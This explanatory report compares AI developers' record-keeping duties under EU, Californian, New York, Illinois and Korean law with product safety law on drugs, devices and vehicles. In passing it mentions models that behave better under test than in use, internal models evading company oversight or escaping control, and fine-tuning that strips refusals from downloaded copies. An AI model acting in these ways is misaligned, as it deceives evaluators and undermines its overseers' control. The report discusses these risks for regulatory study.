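# Record-Keeping and Documentation Duties for Foundation Model Developers, and the Product Safety Rules They Come From

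## What records the law asks for, and which AI rules now ask for them

Record-keeping duties legally require a product's maker to write down how it designed and tested the product and what went wrong after sale, and to keep those records for officials to read. Makers of medicines, medical devices, cars and aircraft have had such duties for decades. Since August 2025, similar duties have applied to companies that train large AI models, first in the European Union and then in California. Duties in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The AI rules take many of their required document types from product safety law, including the technical file and the incident report, and apply them to software that its maker can change overnight and that other firms build into their own products.

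### Models, developers and deployers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). The large models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), such a model must display significant generality and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, added a compute threshold in its guidelines. A model that can generate text or images counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point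 operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

The developer is the company that trains the model and releases or uses it; the AI Act calls it the "provider". A downstream builder makes a product with the finished model, and the deployer uses that product in its own work. If a bank answers its customers with a chatbot from a software firm, and the chatbot runs on a model from OpenAI, then OpenAI is the developer, the software firm is the downstream builder and the bank is the deployer. One company can hold all three roles. The terms also vary between jurisdictions. In SB 53, the developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party.

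A downstream builder can become a developer under EU law if it modifies the model heavily enough, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on narrower data). The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at modifications that use roughly a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Most firms that adapt a large model to their own trade use far less. According to Latham & Watkins, a firm that does cross the threshold takes on a developer's duties only for its own modifications.

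### Keeping, drawing up, reporting and publishing

The law distinguishes four duties that people often conflate when they discuss AI transparency. Keeping a record means preserving what the work itself produces, such as test results, complaints or the message in which a manager approved a release. Drawing up a document means writing something for a reader, such as a manufacturer's technical file. Reporting means sending information to an authority, on a schedule or after an event. Publishing means making information available to everyone.

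SB 53 contains all four. A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", an account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and post it on its website. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. If it blacks out trade secrets or security details in a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

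A company can meet one of these duties without meeting another. It might publish a summary of a safety test and delete the raw results a month later, or keep complete test logs without telling anyone outside the company. The retention clause in SB 53 covers only the redacted material, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a nearly identical clause. Neither clause requires a developer to keep the scores and transcripts it used to write its summary.

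EU rules give the regulator more documentation to inspect than US state laws do, but give the public less to read. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance with the AI Act, completes a standard documentation form before release, keeps it for ten years, and gives it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for foundation models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code only recommends making this documentation public, though the Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of the training data.

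### What records are for

Record-keeping duties make engineers examine their designs before any outsider sees the records. An engineer who must write down why a remaining hazard is acceptable has to find a reason, and sometimes cannot. Safety specialists value this effect on design, but it is the hardest benefit of record-keeping to measure.

Regulators need records because no agency has the staff to rerun every drug trial or crash-test every model of car. Inspectors instead read the manufacturer's file and test what looks doubtful. After an accident, investigators need records to establish what state the product was in and what happened in the minutes before the failure, because witnesses are poor sources for both.

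Records can also serve as evidence in court, where an injured person may have to show what the maker knew and when, and the maker may want to show that it took care. Latham & Watkins advises AI developers that thorough documentation under the Code may help them defend against claims for damages.

These uses conflict. Frank notes about a weakness help designers but can hurt the company badly in litigation, so its lawyers have reason to prefer that staff write less. Engineers keep a design document useful by revising it with every change, but an accident record is useful only if nobody could have edited it after the event. Product safety law handles this by requiring several files, each with its own rules. A single "documentation duty" for AI would have the same problem.

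### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

The modern duty on drug makers owes much to the thalidomide disaster. In October 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative, and doctors later gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By the usual estimate, it caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961.

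In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The federal drug law of 1938 required a maker to submit evidence of safety, and the application took effect automatically after a set period unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer on the case, repeatedly objected that the evidence was incomplete, and Merrell never won approval.

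Thalidomide reached American patients without FDA approval. The law let companies distribute unapproved drugs for investigation under loose conditions, and Merrell had supplied about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 people. When the FDA tried to trace the tablets in 1962, it found that many of the doctors had no record of how many they had received or which patients had taken them. Better records would have let officials find the women who still had the drug at home.

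Senator Estes Kefauver was already pressing for drug legislation before the thalidomide scandal, mainly over prices, but his bill had stalled. The scandal revived it in altered form, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962. The amendments are best known for requiring proof that a drug works, but they also required the holder of a drug's approval to keep records of clinical experience with the drug and to report from them as the FDA directed. Companies running trials had related duties. FDA officers could now see, copy and verify the records. Failing to keep them became an offence whether or not the drug had hurt anybody, and the FDA could withdraw the drug's approval if a company failed repeatedly or deliberately.

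### The product regimes that AI law draws on

Medicines have the longest chain of records. A maker submits a dossier of laboratory, manufacturing and trial data to get approval, and documents every batch it produces. Once the medicine is on sale, the maker must collect and analyse reports of harm, which is called pharmacovigilance.

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires technical documentation on each device and a plan for monitoring it in use. Device makers in most countries also keep a risk management file under the international standard ISO 14971. The FDA's quality rules have incorporated a companion standard, ISO 13485, since February 2026.

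General EU product law covers goods such as toys, lifts and radio equipment. In many cases the manufacturer checks its own product, draws up a technical file, signs a declaration that the product meets the legal requirements and attaches the CE mark. Authorities may ask for the file later. The AI Act's high-risk rules follow this pattern.

Vehicle makers in the EU need official approval of each vehicle type before sale, while those in the United States certify their own vehicles under a 1966 statute. After a series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles, Congress passed the TREAD Act of 2000, which requires manufacturers to send the regulator regular data on injury claims, complaints and warranty work.

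Aviation authorities certify the design of an aircraft type, and each individual aircraft then builds up its own maintenance history. Large aircraft also carry flight data and cockpit voice recorders, which investigators read after an accident under procedures that states have agreed by treaty.

The EU's REACH regulation of 2006 requires companies that make or import a tonne or more of a chemical substance in a year to register it with data on its properties and hazards. Suppliers of hazardous substances must also pass a safety data sheet down the supply chain. The sheet is a close precedent for the information that foundation model developers must now give to those who build on their models.

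### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies the chapter on foundation models from 2 August 2025. The article on fines for these developers has applied since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to evaluate models and restrict their sale took effect the same day. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

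The chapter has two tiers, neither of which depends on the developer's revenue. Every developer that places a foundation model on the EU market must draw up technical documentation and give downstream builders the information they need, although free and open-source models are exempt from both requirements. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models, and the open-source exemption does not apply to them. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate others. Developers in the upper tier must also assess and reduce systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft.

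Most large Western developers have chosen to show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, but the Act still binds them, and they have to show the AI Office by other means that they comply.

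Following the Code gives a developer less legal protection than following an officially recognised technical standard does in ordinary EU product law. A manufacturer that follows such a standard is presumed to comply, and the burden moves to the regulator. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states in its preamble that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Signatories gain a recognised way to demonstrate compliance and, according to the Commission, more legal certainty, but the AI Office may still find them in breach.

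The Act's rules for high-risk systems are separate and depend on how AI is used. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. These rules contain the Act's most detailed record-keeping requirements, including automatic logs, but they do not apply yet. The amending regulation moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A high-risk system already on the market before its start date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The rules cover a foundation model developer only if it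 also supplies a high-risk system, but its customers will need information from it to meet their own duties.

### The American state laws and South Korea

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws with a common structure. Each applies to "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and sets heavier duties for "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish the risk framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

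SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, done something without meaningful human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escaped control. The definition doesn't cover a model that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time.

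California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Under that version, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, which makes the rule close to a registration system.

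The Illinois law, SB 315, was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the duty to write and publish a framework begins only on 1 January 2028. Annual independent audits begin on the same day, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the Illinois, California and New York statutes together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. That is probably right for the published documents, but so far only Illinois requires the audits.

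South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, a category close to the EU's high-risk uses, to prepare and keep documents showing what they did to make it safe and reliable. Companies with systems above a computing threshold, which the Act leaves to a presidential decree, must assess and reduce risks across the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry.

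| Law | Scope | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all foundation models | Developers placing a model on the EU market; guideline threshold 10²³ FLOP | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or by designation | As above |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses, and AI in regulated products | 2 December 2027 (uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |
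| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | High-impact AI; systems above a computing threshold set by decree | 22 January 2026 |

These thresholds differ widely. A new model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations falls in the EU's upper tier, so its developer must give the AI Office a full account of its risks, but the model triggers no duty under the three state laws. The count can also rise after the first training run, because California and New York both include the computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. A model that began at 8 × 10²⁵ operations and received another 3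 × 10²⁵ in later training would total 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over those states' threshold. A developer near the threshold therefore needs to keep a running total of its computing use from the first day of training to know whether the laws apply to it.

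## The case for borrowing from product safety, premise by premise

The argument for giving foundation model developers the record-keeping duties of other manufacturers has six premises:

1. The developer knows things about its model that outsiders cannot learn in any other way.
2. There is an identifiable product with a specified use. This is doubtful because people put foundation models to uses that the developer never named.
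3. The duties can attach to a moment when the product enters the market.
4. The developer can follow the product after release.
5. Harm appears as events that people can trace to the product. The doubt here is that a model's output usually passes through a person's judgement, or another firm's software, before anyone gets hurt.
6. Someone can act on the records. Regulators may lack the staff to read them or the power to respond.

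If all six premises hold, duties like those in product safety law are worth imposing. If one fails, some duties can still be worthwhile. For example, a technical file is useful even if the developer can't track the model after release, but an incident file is nearly useless if the developer never hears about incidents.

### The main positions

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (December 2023) makes the most ambitious case. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category. It judged the models at least as complex as those devices and more novel, with risks that could be as severe. Its 16 recommendations include documentation and incident disclosure, but also a requirement that a regulator approve each model before sale.

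The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a January 2024 memo, makes a more modest proposal. It reports discussions among a group of former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, who did not always agree. The memo calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and suggests that drug-style testing fits finished applications better than the underlying models. But it argues that documentation requirements alone "would already be a step-change", because staff who must document their work examine it more closely and enforcement agencies would have records to use in investigations.

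Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, is more doubtful about the comparison. His essay *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) lists what drug approval assumes, and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) develops the list. Drug regulators can identify the product and the firm responsible for it. They know most of the ways a drug can hurt people and can estimate the odds. They can also tell when a firm is developing and testing a drug. Frontier AI fits all of these assumptions poorly. For example, a fine-tuned copy of a model may or may not be a new product, and nobody can put a probability on a kind of harm that has never happened. Carpenter and Ezell add that conditions could change and that they have not proved approval impossible.

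Their target is approval, meaning compulsory testing plus a government veto, so much of the list does not apply to record-keeping. But they also argue that a regulator's ability to set rules for testing depends heavily on its power to refuse approval, and this does matter for record-keeping. A drug maker with poor trial records cannot sell the drug, whereas an AI developer with poor records can sell its product and defend the records later. Lawmakers who require records without the veto give up much of the incentive that made drug companies keep good ones.

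Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that developers should want to keep records to protect themselves. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even where the whole industry did less. In 1932 a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver aboard because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost, even though many tugs had none. A court could similarly judge an AI company against the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The framework calls for companies to document their decisions about risk. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough governance records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get.

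That evidence comes from another industry, and it favours companies whose records show care. Damaging records can hurt a company in court, so the companies whose records the public most needs have the least incentive to keep them.

### Which proposals have become law

Lawmakers have largely adopted the documentation proposals of 2023 and 2024, but not the proposal for approval before sale. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on foundation models, developers must now document a model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. That covers most of what the AI Now memo described as the minimum. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protection in June 2025, and California enacted forms of both in SB 53 three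 months later.

| Ada Lovelace Institute proposal, December 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notice to regulators of large training runs | Partly law in the EU: developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that they will |
| Documentation of models and datasets | Law in the EU since August 2025, with exemptions for open-source models |
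| Approval by a regulator before sale | Not law in the EU, California, New York or Illinois |
| Independent audits before approval | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, but not as a condition of sale |
| Disclosure of incidents | Law in the EU for models with systemic risk, and in California; New York follows in January 2027 |
| Clearer liability along the supply chain | The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025 |

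### What only the developer knows

Much of what a regulator would want to know about a model exists only inside the company that trained it. Staff know what data they used, which tests they ran before release and which results worried them. Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry has "systemic opacity in key areas", including data acquisition, safety practices, testing before release and effects after it.

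Outsiders can test a released model for themselves, which weakens the premise for the model's visible behaviour. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, while hardly anyone can repeat a drug trial, and researchers and journalists often find faults within days. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that behavioural tests can mislead, for example when the test questions were already in the training data or when training has taught a model to behave better under test than in use. To rule out the first problem, an outsider needs the developer's record of the training data.

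Developers' public statements do not fill the gap either. *Silent Revision* (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each developer's account of what it had changed, and measured how many material changes to the commitments the accounts left out. It concluded that readers can seldom follow the revisions from these accounts, and that the failures are not random. Outsiders can make the same comparison without a developer's help, but only between published documents, and it does not show them why a developer dropped a commitment.

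A harder doubt is whether developers themselves know enough. Drug companies look for liver damage because they know from decades of research how drugs cause it and how to measure it. AI testers have no comparable catalogue of harms, so they mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A developer's file can therefore show what its staff tested without showing everything the model can do. A regulator can still use the file to see what nobody has checked.

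Some of the information may not exist until a law demands it. Carpenter and Ezell note that developers may never write down the details of their internal tests, in which case a duty to disclose them would produce nothing without a duty to record them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (August 2024) offers a precedent from drug regulation, citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

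### Market entry, and models that never reach the market

Product safety duties need a starting date, usually the date the product is placed on the market. Under the AI Act, a developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, even for free. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include access through an API (which lets other software call the model), a chatbot on a website, a mobile app and a file in a public repository. The date is easy to find for a model that a company sells.

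The hard case is a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. A company could also keep a model to itself permanently. An internal model can be riskier than a public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to change the company's code or start new training runs. No customers can complain about it, and no outside researchers can test it.

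Whether EU law covers internal models depends on several linked definitions. The Act's scope clause mentions foundation models only where a developer places them on the market. It covers AI systems (models combined with tools and an interface) more broadly, including those a company puts into service for its own use. Under the Act's preamble, a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. An internal model needs tools and access to do useful work, so it will normally be part of a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most internal models in regular use.

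Pistillo also goes through the objections and calls the question open. The European Commission's test is narrower than Kwon and Casper's reading. Under that test, internal use counts if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might meet that test, but one that only suggests experiments for the next model might not. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

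The Code of Practice requires a detailed Model Report when a developer places a model with systemic risk on the market. But if the model stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus a report if something goes seriously wrong.

California and New York regulate internal use directly. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. It must also review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither statute sets a threshold for extensive use. The quarterly summaries on internal use do not have to include test data, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check them. Officials will be able to see from New York's register which companies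 to ask, but not which internal models those companies have.

Product safety law can apply before a product enters the market. Thalidomide reached American patients as an investigational drug, and the 1962 amendments covered trials as well as sales. An internal model resembles an investigational drug more than an approved one. The case for keeping records before release is arguably stronger for models, because a failed drug normally goes unused, while a thief who copies an unreleased model can use it immediately.

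Lawmakers could therefore attach duties to an earlier event with a clear date. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on US certification of aircraft types, would require developers to get permission before starting a large training run. The EU's two-week notice already depends on computing power rather than sale, although a company that never meant to sell its model could argue that it is not a "provider" and owes no notice. Detection would remain a problem, and *Certified Safe* puts unauthorised internal use first among its scheme's difficulties. However, large training runs need large data centres, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies renting out the computers could notice such runs.

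### Following a model after release

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can track how the model is used more closely than a drug maker can track how its pills are used. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so it can count requests, identify customers and cut off access. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found that fifteen already have technology in commercial operation. The ratings don't establish that this technology would satisfy a regulator or defeat someone determined to evade it.

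The developer sees less of how its model is used when customers reach it through another company's cloud platform, because the platform handles the requests. Close monitoring also reduces users' privacy, a problem that rarely arose in product safety law. Ansari compares inspecting individual queries to surveilling communications, and thinks it is unsettled whether privacy law allows as much inspection as effective enforcement would need.

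Ansari looks for guidance in three older monitoring systems. Under anti-money-laundering rules, banks in more than 200 jurisdictions identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, which suggests that intermediaries can check huge numbers of small events. Drug surveillance tracks medicines as patients use them, and the regulator runs the reporting system, so a company with something to hide has less control over what gets reported. Aviation separates incident reporting from legal blame and gives investigations to a body independent of both airlines and regulators. Ansari finds that none of the three matches AI closely. The banking comparison fits best when models run on company servers, and it works only where an intermediary fills the bank's role.

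Downloadable models often have no such intermediary. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Some developers publish them, and anyone who downloads the file can run the model on their own hardware without the developer seeing any requests. Ansari leaves these private copies outside the ratings. Users can also fine-tune a copy until it no longer refuses harmful requests. A car maker can write to registered owners, but according to Kierans and colleagues, a developer cannot easily recall or patch a model it has released this way.

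A downloadable model has a clear date of market entry under EU law, which is the day its file is uploaded. After that, the developer cannot see how it is used. To qualify for the open-source exemption from documentation duties, the developer must also publish the model's architecture and usage information. The exemption makes some sense because outsiders can examine the model itself, which they cannot do when it stays on a company's servers. But they cannot learn from the weights which tests the developer ran. A developer whose downloadable model has systemic risk gets no exemption and must track and report serious incidents, even though it cannot see how people use the model.

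The duty can still make sense, because most manufacturers are in the same position. A toy maker never sees its toys in use and learns about injuries from parents, shops and hospitals. Record-keeping after release requires only that news of harm can reach the maker. A developer of downloadable models can publish an address for complaints and stay in touch with the firms that build on its model, though it will still miss a great deal. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the sites that host model files to remove dangerous models and alert regulators, but the AI Act's chapter on foundation models puts its duties on developers. Testing before release matters more because nobody can correct downloaded copies later, and it should cover what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

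### Whether the paperwork is worth its cost

Critics say these duties will do more harm than they prevent. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes in its August report, described licensing, transparency mandates and compulsory audits as a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Supporters concede part of this. The same report calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and benefit large companies. There is little evidence from AI itself, because the first duties are little more than a year old.

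The cost of drug regulation is a poor guide to the cost of record-keeping. Carpenter and Ezell observe that most of the expense of drug approval comes from the experiments that precede the regulator's decision. Writing up a test costs far less than running it. For most foundation models, EU law mainly requires documentation. Developers of models with systemic risk must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, which could be expensive.

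According to SB 53's findings, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. For a company with a good framework, the law adds little cost and, for now, little safety. It matters more for companies that had written less, and for any company later tempted to drop a commitment.

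The burden of record-keeping depends heavily on a developer's size. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million, and one per cent of that, $1 million, would pay several people to keep records. The objection is strongest for small companies, because the EU's basic duties apply whatever a company's revenue and, by the Commission's estimate, cover models down to about one billion parameters. A small company selling such a model under a closed licence must prepare the same kinds of document as Google. The American state laws largely avoid this problem through their revenue threshold, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend harmonising state rules to reduce the burden further.

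Paperwork can also cost money without making anyone safer. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures.

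Avoiding that result requires staff to read the files and fines large enough to influence companies. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and no AI regulator has a staff close to that size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives California's maximum fine as $1 million per violation. For a company just over the state's $500 million revenue threshold, that is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

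## The technical file: describing a model to regulators and to those who build on it

A technical file lets a trained outsider check a manufacturer's claim that its product meets the rules. The reader may be an inspector who has never visited the factory and opens the file years after the designers have left. The manufacturer therefore has to describe the product, name the requirements it must meet, and include enough evidence for the reader to reach the same conclusion.

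Most EU product laws use a 2008 decision as the template for the technical file. The manufacturer describes the product, supplies drawings with the explanations needed to understand them, analyses the risks, lists the technical standards it followed, and adds its calculations and test reports. A toy maker's file would show how the toy fits together, what it contains, and whether small parts came off in testing.

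### What a medical device maker writes down

Medical device makers follow a much more detailed version, in Annex II of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). The manufacturer begins with the device's name, identifying code and intended purpose. It states who should use the device, on which patients and for which conditions, and gives the warnings. It then explains how the device works, what is new about it and which materials touch the body, and summarizes its earlier versions of the device and similar devices on the market.

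The file includes every label, and the instructions for use in the languages of the countries where the product is sold. The company also describes the design stages, the production processes and how it validated them, and identifies every site where design or manufacturing takes place, including those of suppliers and subcontractors.

An inspector can check all this because the manufacturer must also link each legal requirement to its evidence. For each of the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, the manufacturer states whether it applies to the device and, if not, why not. If it does apply, the manufacturer identifies the method it used to show compliance, the exact document that contains the evidence, and that document's place in the file. An inspector who doubts that the alarm on an infusion pump is loud enough can follow the reference to the test report.

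The manufacturer must include full test reports, with the complete protocols, the methods of data analysis and its own critical analysis of the results. Software makers describe tests done in-house and in a simulated or real user environment, covering every operating system named in the instructions. A company that ran no new tests has to explain why, for instance by showing that it tested identical materials for an earlier version.

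### What a model developer writes down

The developer of a foundation model must prepare two sets of documents under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. The first is technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, provided only on request. The second is information for downstream builders, which must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own legal duties.

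The European Union's *Annex XI* lists the minimum content of the regulators' version. The developer describes what tasks the model performs, the kinds of system it suits, its usage policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), inputs and outputs, and licence. The developer also explains the training process, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the computing power and the energy used. Developers of models with systemic risk add their evaluation methods and results, their adversarial testing and the architecture of the surrounding system. The level of detail depends on the model's size and risk.

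The European Commission's *Annex XII* gives a shorter list for builders. It repeats most of the general description and adds practical matters such as software versions, the maximum size of an input and how the model connects to other hardware and software. It omits the reasons for design choices and the computing power and energy used.

The Code of Practice combines both lists in one document. Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, who chaired the drafting of its transparency chapter, provide a Model Documentation Form with a set of boxes beside each item to show who may receive it. The main fields are these:

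| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name, versions, release dates, and any earlier model it derives from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that a file or web address is the genuine model | Yes | Yes | No |
| General architecture; types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
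| Usage policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integration instructions, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of licence |
| Training stages and reasons for the main choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types and sources of data, and how the developer cleaned it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained the data; checks for illegal material and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
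| Size of the data sets | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | Days, and days per type of chip | Range | No |
| Computing power used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

National authorities get less precise figures than the AI Office and must request them through that office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities usually make these requests when checking a high-risk system that one company built on another company's model.

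The developer must make the builders' fields available without waiting for a request. Builders can also ask for more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. A developer that has signed the Code must answer within 14 days unless the circumstances are exceptional. The right to ask matters because none of the standard fields for builders covers how well the model performs. A firm planning a chatbot for pharmacies would learn from those fields that the model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters and that its training data came partly from web crawling, but it would have to ask how often the model gets a dose wrong.

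The developer may still protect its trade secrets. The 14-day deadline comes from the Code, so it binds only companies that have signed it. Someone who builds on an exempt open-source model has no right under Article 53 to any of this information.

### The device file and the model form compared

| Subject | Medical device file | Model Documentation Form |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose, users, patients, conditions and warnings | Intended uses or prohibited uses, in about 200 words |
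| Earlier products | Previous generations and similar devices | Models from which this one derives |
| Design | Design stages, working principles, key parts | Architecture in about 20 words; main design choices and reasons |
| Ingredients | Raw materials in key parts or touching the body | Type, source, size and cleaning of the data |
| Manufacture | Processes, validation, and all sites including suppliers' | Training stages, time, computing power and energy; no list of sites |
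| Legal requirements | Each requirement, with the method and the location of the evidence | No equivalent |
| Tests | Results, full protocols and critical analysis | No field |
| Risks | Benefit-risk analysis and results of risk management | No field |
| Instructions | All labels and instructions for use | Usage policy and integration instructions |

If a developer writes the recommended length in every field that has one, the form comes to about 3,000 words of prose. It is shorter than a device file, but the more important difference is that it only describes the model. A device maker uses its file to argue, with evidence, that the device meets a list of safety requirements. The AI Act sets no such list for an ordinary foundation model, so an inspector can check whether the description is complete and accurate but has no standard for deciding whether the model is safe enough.

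The form's omission of test results is harder to justify. Article 53 requires the documentation to cover the testing process and "the results of its evaluation". Annex XI gives details of evaluation only for models with systemic risk. Their developers document their tests under the Code's safety and security chapter, which also requires the Model Report. The developer of a model without systemic risk could therefore complete the form without reporting any test scores. It is uncertain whether that would satisfy Article 53, so a careful developer would attach its results.

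### A file without an intended purpose

Much of a device file depends on the device's intended purpose, which the manufacturer uses to decide which risk class applies, which safety requirements are relevant and which patients to include in a trial. A thermometer maker doesn't have to show that its product can measure blood pressure. A foundation model has no comparable limit, so the Code's form lets a developer list the uses it intends or only the uses it restricts, and write "N/A" if either would conflict with the model's licence.

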